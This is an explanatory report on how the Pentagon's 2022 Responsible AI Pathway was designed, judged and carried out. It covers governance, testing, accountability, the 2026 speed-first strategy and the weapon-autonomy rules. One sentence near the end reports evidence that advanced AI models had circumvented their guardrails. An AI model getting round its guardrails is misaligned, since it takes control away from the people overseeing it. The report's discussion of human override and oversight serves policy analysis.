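# How the Pentagon's 2022 Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway was judged, and how far it was carried out

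## What the Pathway asked the Pentagon to do

The DoD Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway (the Pathway) is the US Department of Defense's plan for putting its ethical principles for artificial intelligence into practice. The department, commonly known as the Pentagon and called the Department of War under the current administration, released the plan on 22 June 2022. The 47-page plan has 64 numbered tasks, each with an office in charge. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) leads on the plan, and the initials also refer to the officer's office.

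Military AI includes much more than weapons. Maven, a flagship project that began in 2017, identifies objects in imagery and video so that analysts know where to look. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress, covered uses that included automatic target recognition and agentic AI (software that carries out a chain of steps by itself). CDAO officials told GAO that the department had reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026. The ethical principles apply to all of them, including administrative uses as well as those in combat.

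### From principles to a plan

The CDAO's *Department's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway Maps the Journey* (2022), which announced the plan, dates the effort to 2018. That year, the National Defense Strategy called for lawful and ethical use of AI, and Congress told the Pentagon to develop "appropriate" ethical, legal and other policies for it. This left the content largely to the department, which turned to the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers under Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The board consulted for 15 months and delivered its recommendations, *AI Principles*, in October 2019. Mark Esper, then Secretary of Defense, adopted five principles in February 2020. According to the CDAO, no other military had adopted such principles before.

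In plain words, the AI Ethical Principles are these:

1. Responsible. People exercise appropriate judgment and care, and they remain answerable for how they develop, deploy and use AI.
2. Equitable. The department takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias.
3. Traceable. The relevant staff understand the technology and how its makers developed it, and the methods, data sources and documentation are open to audit.
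4. Reliable. Each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses for the whole of its life.
5. Governable. Engineers design systems to do their intended job and to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and it must be possible to disengage or shut down a system that behaves in ways nobody intended.

The principles leave open how much judgment is "appropriate" and which staff are "relevant", and they set no threshold for bias or for passing a test. In the Department of Defense's February 2020 press release, *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, officials described the principles as building on the Constitution, the federal statutes on the armed forces, the law of war and existing treaties, which already bound the military whatever technology it used. The principles were meant to address ambiguities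 that AI adds.

In a memo dated 26 May 2021, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks reaffirmed the five principles, which describe qualities that an AI system and its users should have (Department of Defense, 2021). To put them into practice, she laid down six "foundational tenets", which are areas in which the department has to act.

Governance, the first tenet, covers oversight bodies and rules, both across the department and within each component (the Pentagon's word for any organization inside it, such as a military service, a combatant command or a defense agency). Warfighter trust covers education for the people who use AI and a framework for testing it. The product and acquisition lifecycle tenet covers the tools and policies for building and buying AI. Requirements validation applies earlier, when officers write down what a system must be able to do before the military acquires it. Hicks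 wanted Responsible AI (the Pentagon's name for designing, developing, deploying and using AI in line with its principles) in those documents from the outset. The ecosystem tenet covers work with universities, companies, other agencies and allies. The last tenet, workforce, covers recruiting, training and keeping people who know the subject.

Hicks gave the drafters 150 days to finish the Pathway, which put the deadline in late October 2021. She signed it on 21 June 2022, about eight months late. The finished document adds a goal for each tenet. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon unveils long-awaited plan for implementing 'responsible AI'*, the governance goal is for officials to modernize their structures so that oversight of AI is continuous, and to give users and developers a clear way to report concerns.

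### Trust as the route to adoption

The Pathway's stated end state is trust, which serves a practical purpose. In GAO's summary of the reasoning, responsible AI speeds the adoption of AI by overcoming uncertainty and hesitancy. This presumably works roughly as follows. Operators who don't know when a system fails will either leave it switched off or rely on it too heavily. Testing shows where the system works and where it doesn't, and training teaches this to operators. They can then use the system where it is reliable, and commanders have less reason to hold it back.

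In her memo, Hicks wrote of capabilities that are both "trusted and trustworthy". The second word adds a requirement, since a good briefing might lead people to trust an untrustworthy system. The testing framework she described was to combine real-time monitoring, measures of an algorithm's confidence in its output, and user feedback.

The Pathway was therefore not meant to slow the adoption of AI. Hicks's definition of governance includes incentives to accelerate adoption, and Lloyd Austin, then Secretary of Defense, denied that the department had to choose between advanced technology and its values. The department's structure reflects the same view. Under the Department of Defense charter *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2024), the CDAO is the principal officer for accelerating AI adoption and also leads on applying the AI Ethical Principles. One office can do both jobs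 if careful testing does bring faster adoption, but that is a theory about how people and organizations behave, and it could be wrong. If the two jobs conflict in a given case, the same officer has to decide which takes priority.

### How a line of effort works

The Pathway calls each task a "line of effort" and gives it a number, a description of what to produce or do, and a lead office. The first digit of the number shows the tenet, so 1.2.4 belongs to governance and 2.1.2 to warfighter trust.

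The Pathway sets few firm deadlines. FCW's *The Pentagon's plan for 'responsible AI'* (2022) mentions estimated timelines and picks out two definite deadlines, both for the officials each component names to lead on Responsible AI. Within six months of the plan's approval, they were to tell the CDAO about barriers. Within a year, they were to submit their exemplary uses of AI, best practices, ways systems had failed, and strategies for reducing risk. The second report is sensible because one service can easily learn from failures another has already had.

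Line of effort 2.1.2, a typical one, calls for a toolkit for testing AI. Under its charter, the CDAO develops such methods and tools for the department. Suppose a Navy office is buying software to pick out ships in satellite pictures, while the Army is buying something similar for vehicles. Without a common toolkit, their testers will choose different measures, and nobody will be able to compare the results. With one, both could run the same kinds of checks, such as how well accuracy holds up on images unlike those in the training data, or whether predictions made with 90 percent confidence are right about nine times in ten. The CDAO supplies the toolkit, while the Navy and the Army do the testing and bear the consequences of the results.

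The CDAO can finish and publish a toolkit while the Navy office keeps testing as it did before, or hardly tests at all. Completing a line of effort of this sort is evidence that the department has a means of carrying out the principles, but separate evidence is needed to show that anybody uses it.

Other tasks depend on the components from the start. Line 1.2.4 is an inventory of the department's AI, which matters because an office can't oversee systems it doesn't know about. The CDAO used GameChanger, a document-search tool on the Pentagon's Advana data platform, to collect the data. It also worked on the purchasing tasks with the team behind Tradewind, a Pentagon effort to make AI easier to buy. Most of the Pathway is administrative work of this kind, though a few tasks touch on the review of weapons.

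### Who coordinates and who executes

The CDAO coordinates the work centrally, writing guidance and policy and tracking progress. The components carry out their own tasks and have to identify the people and resources they need themselves. CDAO officials told GAO that naming a Responsible AI lead in each component was among the first tasks the department completed.

Those leads report to the CDAO. The components can take shared problems to the Responsible AI Working Council, which wrote the Pathway. Hicks's 2021 memo filled the council with colonels, Navy captains and civilians of equal standing from the military departments, the Joint Staff, US Special Operations Command and a dozen or so central offices. The lawyers, budget staff, weapons testers, privacy office and Inspector General (the department's internal watchdog) all had seats. The council can spot a problem that crosses organizational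 lines or pass a good practice from the Air Force to the Army, but its members are too junior to settle disputes between the services.

That falls to a higher body, the CDAO's governing council, which sits at the level of four-star generals and admirals. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon elevates key AI governance body* reports that it replaced a three-star steering group and absorbed more than 20 working groups and forums that the new office had inherited. The CDAO chairs the council and reports its views to the deputy secretary. Gregory Allen, a former strategy director at the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, one of the CDAO's predecessors, welcomed the council's higher rank but asked which issues it would decide and which it would only advise on. Margaret Palmieri, the deputy CDAO, replied in effect that the office would decide whatever the deputy secretary delegated to it. The 2024 charter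 went a little further by giving the council the job of resolving issues over the adoption and use of AI, but it didn't list those issues.

The same charter gives the CDAO "authority, direction, and control" over the office's own staff, but for the rest of the department it uses the word "coordinate". The CDAO may issue binding policy that assigns duties to other parts of the Pentagon. But the rest of the department must first have a chance to comment on a draft, and duties for Army, Navy or Air Force officials must go through the civilian secretaries of those services. If an Army office neglects its task, the CDAO can therefore remind it, but only the office's own superiors or the department's top leaders can order it to act.

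The CDAO reported directly to the Secretary of Defense under its charter, but in August 2025 the Pentagon placed it beneath the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering.

### Internal policy, and what follows for enforcement

The Pathway is internal policy, not a law passed by Congress or an agreement with other countries. Its standing is informal even among the Pentagon's own rules. The Department of War's current rulebook for making rules, *DoW Issuances Program* (2026), lists five kinds of document that codify policy, and the Pathway is none of them: directives, instructions, manuals, directive-type memorandums and administrative instructions. The rulebook also allows secretarial-level policy memorandums to establish policy outside the formal process. The Pathway, a strategy signed by the deputy secretary, is closest to one of these.

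The Pentagon has to issue direction to the public in the Code of Federal Regulations. The Pathway is not there, so it binds nobody outside the department. A software company doesn't have to follow any part of it until a contracting officer writes that part into a contract, and a citizen who learns that the testing toolkit is unfinished has no evident ground for suing the Pentagon. Inside the department, the plan relies on the ordinary chain of command, which is strong in a military organization but works only as long as its leaders care about the result. They can also change their minds without asking Congress. In a January 2026 memorandum, the Secretary applied the term Responsible AI to the use of models free from usage restrictions that might limit lawful military applications.

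The Pathway has more authority over weapons, because a formal directive refers to it. In January 2023 the Pentagon revised Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapon systems. According to the Department of Defense's summary, the new text requires the design, development, deployment and use of systems with AI capabilities to be consistent with both the AI Ethical Principles and the Pathway. A directive is one of the five formal kinds of document, but it is hard to tell how much authority this reference gives the Pathway. One can ask whether a drone's software is reliable or governable, as the principles require, but most of the Pathway's 64 lines of effort are tasks for offices, and it is not obvious what it would mean for a drone to be consistent with them.

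The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* examined the CDAO's handling of AI. Its table of recommendations lists one recommendation to the CDAO as "closed", which means that inspectors have verified the correction. Another is "resolved", which means only that managers have agreed to act or have proposed a remedy.

GAO is outside the Pentagon and reports to Congress, but it too can only make recommendations. In October 2026 it made recommendations on Responsible AI to the Pentagon and suggested that Congress consider directing the Pentagon to carry out earlier GAO recommendations on similar AI matters.

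## Supporters of the Pathway, and the objection that safeguards slow the military

Most experts who commented on the Pathway in June 2022 welcomed it. In the days after the release, reporters interviewed more than half a dozen analysts and current and former officials for DefenseScoop's *Pentagon reaches important waypoint in long journey toward adopting ‘responsible AI’*. They spoke for themselves, not for the think tanks and companies that employed them.

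Many of them also had ties to the work they were judging. Allen, the former strategy director at the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, was by then at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Jane Pinelis still worked at the Pentagon, as its chief for AI assurance, which mostly means testing. David Spirk, a former chief data officer of the department, had helped to shape the CDAO and now advised CalypsoAI, an AI security company. Kim Crider, a retired major general, worked for Deloitte, which sells consulting to the Pentagon. Megan Lamberth of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another think tank, had no evident personal tie. Insiders' views are worth hearing because they know how hard it is to get anything done in the Pentagon, but they have reasons to be kind to a plan they helped prepare or hope to work on.

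### The case for the Pathway

Allen thought even the modest-looking tasks were "actually quite ambitious", because the Pentagon has millions of people and spends hundreds of billions of dollars. He said its leaders need to be able to "know and show" that all of its AI work is ethical, including where lives are at stake. The deputy secretary can't find out whether the department's AI is safe by asking the engineers, as a small company with two AI products can. Even if every AI project in the department were sound, nobody could demonstrate it to Congress without records in a common form, and creating those records takes dull administrative work across dozens of organizations.

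Allen also expected testing to become a bottleneck, because in 2022 the Pentagon generally had no mature procedures for proving that an AI system met the standards for mission-critical or safety-critical functions. If ten teams finished target-recognition systems in the same year and the department had the staff and test ranges to assess only two, the other eight would have to wait, however good they were. Building testing capacity early prevents this delay, though it means spending money before there is much to test.

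I think this is the best argument for the Pathway for readers who care only about speed, since it doesn't rely on ethics. It does depend on the Pentagon insisting on testing before it fields a system, because no queue will form if commanders can skip the tests.

Lamberth liked that the plan specified which offices had "the most skin in the game", which makes clear whom to ask when a task goes undone. She also approved of its flexibility, since new uses of AI may need new kinds of oversight. But she called the Pathway a next step, and wondered how the Pentagon would convey to the services that these tasks mattered and whether the plan would change how they buy AI.

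Crider looked for tasks that would force changes in routine and singled out a planned memorandum from the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, the senior officers who review what new weapons and equipment must be able to do. Such a memorandum could change how every service writes its requirements, while a list of good practices might reach only people who were already interested.

Pinelis made the boldest claim at a CSIS event, where she called the Responsible AI guidelines an "asymmetric advantage over our adversaries". She argued that the United States needs to be better and fast enough, but doesn't have to be the fastest. Her argument holds only if a rival's careless systems fail in ways that hurt the rival more than its head start helps. That is plausible for a system that might shoot down friendly aircraft, but less obvious for software that sorts intelligence reports, where a rival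 can tolerate some errors and fix them as it goes.

Merel Ekelhof, a foreign exchange officer in the CDAO's office, gave a fuller account of why safeguards might not slow the military much. Writing in the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium*, she repeated the Pathway's argument that trust speeds adoption, and called the AI Ethical Principles "force multipliers". She also rejected the idea that one ethical review, or one round of testing before fielding, could make AI responsible. In her view, everyone from the engineers to the commander has a part throughout the system's life, so projects would not have to wait for a single review at the end. Work spread across many people can still slow each of them down a little, and Ekelhof offered no measurements of the net effect.

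### What allied governments did

Allies adopted similar policies at around the same time. NATO agreed on six principles for responsible military AI in October 2021, eight months before the Pathway appeared, and the UK Ministry of Defence published its own policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, in June 2022. Ekelhof, who was working for the Pentagon at the time, compared all three and offered the Pathway as an example to other governments of how to turn principles into practice.

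In February 2023, the United States sought wider agreement by unveiling the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of commitments that any state can endorse. The Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* reproduces the text with a commentary. The declaration calls for military AI to operate within a responsible human chain of command, and for states to minimize unintended bias and accidents and take measures at the relevant stages of a system's life. Much of this resembles the Pentagon's own principles.

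By November 2023, 45 countries had joined the Declaration, including Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, the South China Morning Post reported. China had not joined. In March 2024 the State Department hosted 161 people from 60 countries at the first meeting on the Declaration. By then 54 states had endorsed it, and they planned three working groups, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). In October 2024 Hicks said nearly 60 countries backed it, DefenseScoop reported.

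A respectable number of countries have endorsed the Declaration, but endorsement requires little of them. Libya, for example, could endorse it without setting up a testing program. CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) calls the Declaration a blueprint for a growing consensus, while noting that it is neither a binding treaty nor a detailed framework for regulation.

These policies show at most that many allies accepted the Pathway's general approach, which was that military AI needs principles beyond a bare statement of the law and that governments should apply them from design through to use. No allied government appears to have published a judgment of the plan itself. Hicks did list the Declaration's growing support among the achievements that the CDAO had helped bring about, so the Pentagon saw a connection. But a state can accept the Declaration's ten measures without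 any view on whether the Pentagon's 64 tasks are the right ones.

### The case for speed

In the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January, Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future, "and therefore speed wins". He argued, roughly, that private companies are improving their models so quickly that a military using models months or years old gives away an advantage. In his account, forces also learn by using AI in the field, so the side that fields a system first finds and corrects its faults sooner and moves further ahead. Hegseth concluded that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment presumably means how closely a system's behavior matches what its users intend.

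He gave no estimate of either risk, but his point is serious. An AI failure causes an accident and perhaps an investigation, while the deaths of soldiers who lacked a better tool because it was still in testing may never be connected to the delay. An organization that counts only accidents will therefore tend to be too cautious.

Hegseth wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying them. He told the CDAO to measure how quickly projects deploy AI. Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and the CDAO's superior, complained that the department had never used AI to its full potential, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

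The strategy also creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board under Michael's office, which can waive "non-statutory requirements", or rules that Congress has not put into law. Hegseth's list of "blockers" includes test and evaluation, along with data sharing, contracting, hiring and authorizations to operate (the security approvals that software needs before it runs on a military network). The Pathway is internal policy, so the board could apparently waive a test that only the Pathway requires. Allen's argument about the bottleneck assumes that systems have to be tested, but the Pentagon can now shorten the queue by exempting some systems.

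Hegseth kept the term Responsible AI but changed its meaning. Lopez quotes him defining it as "objectively truthful AI capabilities, employed securely and within the laws governing" the department's activities, in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, an official account of a speech on 12 January. The strategy rules out models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and models whose makers restrict lawful military uses. The original principles were meant to add to what the law requires, but the new definition mainly requires legality, along with security and truthfulness.

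"Gone are the days of equitable AI," Hegseth also said, tying the word to diversity programs and social justice. "Equitable" is one of the five AI Ethical Principles, but that principle concerns unintended bias. For example, software trained mostly on European pictures might recognize trucks well in Europe and badly in the Pacific. It would be biased in the sense of the 2020 principle, and it would also give commanders false information. A tester could justify checking for this under either definition, but might decide not to after hearing the speech.

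Hegseth gave the Pentagon's acquisition chief 180 days, until early July 2026, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. AI companies usually attach usage policies to their models, and Hegseth did not want a supplier deciding what the military may do within the law.

### Where this left the Pathway

The Pentagon does not appear to have rescinded the Pathway or published a revised version. Hegseth's strategy does not mention the Pathway. Its closest reference is an instruction to the CDAO to ensure that "all existing AI policy guidance" aligns with the new directives, which could require extensive rewriting or very little.

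The Pentagon explicitly replaced its 2018 AI strategy and 2020 data strategy with its November 2023 strategy on adopting data, analytics and AI, as GAO recorded. It has issued no similar notice replacing the Pathway. In October 2026, nine months after Hegseth's strategy, GAO still described Responsible AI as the department's way of implementing the AI Ethical Principles, and based its account on the 2022 plan.

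The Pathway still stands on paper, but its position is weaker because Hicks signed it as deputy secretary, and Hegseth's directives are later and come from a higher office. Officials will presumably follow Hegseth where the two conflict, but tasks that don't conflict with his directives, such as the shared toolkit for testing, remain. The Pentagon now uses "Responsible AI" in two senses, and an official can cite whichever suits the project.

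### How analysts replied

Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* noted the same ambiguity in the rules on force. "Any lawful use" suggests that AI need only meet the legal standard that applies to force in general. Yet the strategy does not withdraw the Pentagon's older preference for human control over autonomous weapons, which commanders might interpret differently or ignore. Defense One also acknowledged considerable continuity, since the Biden administration's 2023 strategy had pushed for rapid adoption of commercial models too.

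Mark Dalton, who directs technology policy at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubted that the CDAO could define "model objectivity" in 90 days, as Hegseth had ordered. In the institute's *Tech leader*, he asked what objectivity means when a model assesses an adversary's intentions or recommends which targets to hit first. A model's estimate of what a foreign leader will do next can't be checked when it is made, unlike its count of the tanks in a photograph.

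Dalton also worried about accountability. The strategy lets the CDAO direct the release of data to cleared users with a valid purpose. If somebody then misused an AI system trained on intelligence data, it would be unclear whether the agency that collected the data, the CDAO or the contractor was responsible. He thought the "any lawful use" clause made this worse by letting contractors use such data for any lawful purpose. That reading seems doubtful, because the clause is aimed at restrictions that companies place on the military, but his worry about the CDAO's power over data doesn't depend on that reading.

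Lawyers at Holland & Knight, writing for companies that sell to the Pentagon, warned in *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* that the contract rule creates tension with common commercial guardrails and acceptable-use policies. They suggested that some companies might need separate products for the military.

Within weeks, the Pentagon was in conflict with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. In August a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under a different law. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full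 court to rehear that case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In October, 정 (2026) cited the BBC in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* and reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, later than planned because so many systems contained it.

### Whether safeguards speed adoption or slow it

Hegseth and the Pathway's supporters both want the Pentagon to adopt AI faster, but they disagree about what is holding it back. In 2022 Spirk, like the Pathway, attributed the delay to doubt about whether AI works, while Hegseth attributes it to process.

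Plenty of evidence shows that Pentagon process is slow, but much of it concerns process unrelated to Responsible AI. Kahn, an expert Scientific American interviewed about the removal of Claude, said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes "months and months and months". In 2022, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution said that the Pathway's shared repositories need cloud computing and open access to data, while the Pentagon keeps data in separate silos and restricts access to applications. Most of the blockers Hegseth himself lists are of this kind, and removing them would help the Pathway's supporters as much as anybody. The real conflict is over testing and the conditions that companies attach to their models.

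Early adoption figures also don't settle whether safeguards slow the military. An official told a conference on 9 January 2026 that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's website for commercial chatbots, had drawn more than 800,000 unique users since its launch in December 2025. That is more than a quarter of the department's roughly three million people in about a month. Evidently, people didn't need a long trust-building program before they would try a chatbot. But they did so before Hegseth's waiver board existed, so the figure is no evidence that waivers help. It also includes people who logged in once and never came back.

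The supporters' theory is much more convincing for target-recognition systems than for chatbots that draft memos. A chatbot's user can read the draft and throw it away. An operator who has seconds to decide whether a system has found a missile launcher or a civilian truck can't check its work in the same way, and has to know beforehand when it tends to be wrong.

Replacing models rapidly could make that knowledge harder to acquire. Scientific American points out that every AI model fails in its own ways. If the Pentagon changes models soon after each public release, operators will have to learn a new set of failures each time, and testers will have to repeat at least some of their work. A large enough gain in accuracy would still outweigh some unfamiliarity with the new model.

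The administration has since moved partway back toward testing. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, describes a presidential memorandum of 6 June 2026 that tells national security agencies to speed up adoption and remove unnecessary barriers. It also requires "rigorous security and functionality measures", including testing and evaluation, to protect American troops. Klare attributes the change partly to evidence that advanced models had circumvented their guardrails. The memorandum suggests that officials who want speed no longer regard all testing as an obstacle, though it doesn't prove that testing makes adoption faster.

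The Pathway has also not been fully tried. Its oversight office had filled only three of ten authorized positions by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). If adoption was slow between 2022 and 2025, safeguards may have delayed it, or the Pentagon may have delayed it by never building enough of the testing capacity that Allen wanted.

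Better evidence would come from following similar systems, some fully tested and some with waivers. The Pentagon would need to record when each one reached its users, how often it failed, and how often people overrode it or switched it off. Hegseth ordered measures of deployment speed, usage and effect on the mission. Usage alone could mislead, because people also use systems that they trust too much. Pinelis faced the same difficulty in 2022, when she said that she measured warfighters' trust by whether they would use their equipment. She preferred the term "justified confidence", which requires test results as well as willing users. The waiver board could supply the data on systems with waivers, if it records which tests it waived and what happened to those systems afterward.

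## Criticism that accountability and lethal autonomy were left unsettled

The Pathway's stated end state is trust. The plan uses the word dozens of times, but DefenseScoop found no clear definition in it. Pinelis told reporters that her field tries to avoid the word because it has about 300 definitions, most of them qualitative. She reserved it for troops' willingness to use their equipment and allies' belief that the United States won't field weapons that might kill friendly forces.

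One of those kinds of trust can exist without the other. An air-defense crew may rely on its software every day while an allied air force flying nearby doubts that the software can tell allied aircraft from enemy ones. Usage records would show that the crew trusts the system, but the ally would want test results. Without a definition of trust, an official reporting on whether the Pathway has achieved its aim can pick whichever measure looks better. Pinelis's term "justified confidence" makes this harder.

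### A common vocabulary

In *A Common Language for Responsible AI*, a 2022 paper for CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, Emelia Probasco called the Pathway "an important and exciting step forward", but thought the five AI Ethical Principles were not enough to guide people through developing, buying and operating AI. Engineers have to turn each principle into something they can measure and write into a contract, and several principles bundle different things together.

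Probasco's clearest example is the word "reliable." The Pentagon's definition covers safety, security and effectiveness, which engineers check separately. Checking security may require hacking specialists, while safety may concern what a drone does when it loses its radio link. The definition also doesn't single out consistency over time, which is what engineers usually mean by reliability. Probasco imagined software that correctly recognizes mobile missile carriers 99.99 percent of the time when new, but only 98 percent of the time later. Errors per 10,000 sightings would rise from one to 200.

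She proposed borrowing most of the vocabulary from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was then drafting a framework for managing AI risk. The Pentagon would replace "reliable", "governable" and "equitable" with NIST's terms for reliability, safety and managing bias. It would also add terms it lacked or had only implied, including accuracy, privacy and robustness, which means maintaining performance in varied circumstances. She would have kept "responsible" and "traceable", because the military can demand more of its own people than NIST can demand of the public.

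The change from "equitable" to "managing bias" has a practical purpose. Software may be rightly biased toward the woodland camouflage of one region, and then move with its unit to a region with different patterns. Minimizing bias once, at the design stage, wouldn't help with this, so somebody has to correct the bias in the field, far from the engineers who built the system.

Better terms would not settle how much error is acceptable, though people who agree on what "accuracy" means can at least debate it. Probasco herself noted that a 1 percent error rate has different implications in a logistics system than in a lethal one, and she warned that no vocabulary prevents disaster if officials treat risk management as box-checking.

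### Who answers for a failure

Under the "responsible" principle, personnel remain responsible for the AI they develop, deploy and use. Probasco thought this fitted a military culture in which commanders answer for what they fail to do as well as what they do. A commander who sends an autonomous vehicle somewhere its presence might escalate a conflict is responsible for that judgment, even if the vehicle does nothing aggressive. She thought the responsibility also extended to the people who manage a system's development.

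The principle covers nearly everybody, which makes it hard to apply after an accident. Suppose target-recognition software picks out the wrong truck. The operator accepted its answer, the commander used it in a region where nobody had tested it, the program manager had approved limited test data, and the contractor had trained it on poor images. The principle gives all the military personnel involved some responsibility but no way to divide it among them, and the contractor's share depends on the contract.

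Line of effort 1.1.6, part of the plan's governance goal, concerns the reporting of problems. This is useful because a sergeant who notices that the software fails in fog can tell somebody before it hurts anyone. But someone else also needs a duty to investigate the report and the power to suspend the system, and the sergeant may need protection from an annoyed superior, none of which a reporting channel provides by itself.

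The Pathway also appears to set no penalty of its own for breaching the principles. Ordinary military discipline still applies, so an officer who violates the law of war or disobeys an order can face a court-martial. Other breaches are harder to punish, because an investigator would have to show that someone's judgment fell below an "appropriate" level that nobody has defined. Outsiders can't enforce the principles either, since the plan is internal policy and auditors can only recommend changes.

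The CDAO has since included this among the self-assessment questions for components in its *Pathway to AI Readiness*: "Is there a clear line of accountability for AI-generated outputs and decisions?" It is the right question, but a component assessing itself has an obvious reason to answer yes.

In her CSET paper, Probasco argued that holding anyone accountable for an outcome requires a clear record of the events that led to it. She did not specify what the record should contain. Whether program offices must keep such a record depends less on the Pathway than on the Pentagon's rules for buying software.

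### Human oversight in the purchasing rules

Two researchers at Purdue University, one of whom works in defense acquisition, studied those rules in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, June 2026). They examined the Software Acquisition Pathway, which the Pentagon has made its standard purchasing procedure for software programs. Its name resembles that of the Responsible AI plan, but the two are unconnected.

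Lugo and Davis devised a hypothetical program, Targeting AI, that combines images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator. They took it through the planning phase on paper and checked what the rules required at five points. They rated the rules "explicit" where they contained a direct requirement, such as a named role or mandatory content for a document, "partial" where the guidance was relevant but not specific enough for offices to apply consistently, and "absent" where there was no meaningful guidance. They then took an ordinary flight-planning program through the same steps to see whether any problems with the rules were specific to AI.

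| Concern | Rating for Targeting AI | What the rules leave to each office |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Partial | Standards for the origin and labeling of training data, and which data to keep for retraining |
| Testing | Explicit | Finding and using the CDAO's separate guidance on testing AI |
| Cybersecurity and traceability | Partial | A record linking each release to its data, model and software |
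| Upkeep after fielding | Partial | When a fall in performance should lead to retraining or a new approval |
| Human oversight | Partial | A document or review confirming that people can override the system |

The CDAO deserves credit for the testing rating, which rests on guidance it published in 2024. Human oversight was rated lower, even though Lugo and Davis found substantial guidance on accountability, limits on use and human control in the AI Ethical Principles, Hicks's 2021 memo and the Responsible AI plan. The core instruction for software programs doesn't require them to have an oversight plan or pass a Responsible AI review. A program office could therefore move Targeting AI from planning into development without anyone checking that its operator will be able to override it.

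The flight planner didn't need such a check because its user can compare a proposed route with the fuel, weight and weather data used to plan it. The operator of Targeting AI has to recognize, perhaps under time pressure, when the system is operating in conditions it handles badly, and still be able to overrule it.

The partial rating for traceability is directly relevant to Probasco's point about records. After a targeting failure, the program office might be unable to tell whether the cause was a hacked program, poisoned training data, a compromised model or a faulty component from a supplier. That would make it hard for investigators to establish who was at fault.

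The study is limited because one analyst assigned all the ratings, the program was fictional, and the rules were those in place in November 2025. A careful office might also write an oversight plan without being required to. The study is good evidence that the written rules leave human oversight to the diligence of each office, but it can't show how often that diligence fails. GAO's survey of real AI projects is better suited to that.

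Lugo and Davis recommend giving AI programs their own branch of the purchasing procedure, with mandatory content on oversight and the origin of each release. This would add paperwork, but each office would no longer have to assemble the requirements from scattered documents.

### Lethal autonomy and Directive 3000.09

The Pathway itself set no limits on what a weapon may do without a human. It assigned the CDAO and other officials to explore whether the Pentagon needs a review procedure to keep its warfighting capabilities consistent with the AI Ethical Principles (line 1.4.1). It also committed the department to addressing AI ethics in its coming update of Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomy in weapon systems (line 1.4.2). Relying on the directive was sensible, because it had existed since 2012 and a second set of rules might have contradicted it.

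The directive deals mainly with two kinds of weapon. Once a person activates an autonomous weapon, it can select and attack targets without further human action. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected. The directive's central rule is that a weapon's design must let the people in charge of it exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) already contained this rule. The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a human to approve each shot.

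Hicks approved the revised version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), in January 2023, seven months after she signed the Pathway. It requires two rounds of senior approval for most autonomous weapons. The Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a weapon before formal development starts. Before it reaches troops, the Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman must approve it again, this time with the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment.

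An approved weapon has to go through both rounds of review again if changes to its algorithms, missions, environment or targets take it outside the original approval. Retraining can change how an AI weapon behaves even when its hardware and mission stay the same, and it is hard to decide when that change is large enough to require new reviews.

The 2023 version also partly explains how a weapon could comply with a plan consisting mostly of office tasks. It requires the CDAO and the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to formulate "concrete, testable requirements" for implementing the principles and the Pathway. The under secretary must also oversee work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. The armed services must use AI robust enough to withstand real-world conditions and enemy attempts to fool it. Probasco had found robustness missing from Pentagon guidance months earlier.

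These provisions are firmer than anything in the principles, but the first two order officials to write requirements and set thresholds, so a drone designer can't use them until that is done. The process has also lost a check since 2023, because the CDAO now works under the same under secretary it is supposed to write the requirements with.

Semi-autonomous weapons don't need the senior approvals. Neither do some autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles under an operator's supervision, if they attack objects and not people. Certain non-lethal systems, such as jammers, are also exempt when used against equipment. Ordinary purchasing and weapons rules still apply to all of these. The directive doesn't forbid a weapon that selects human targets by itself, but such a weapon would need both rounds of approval.

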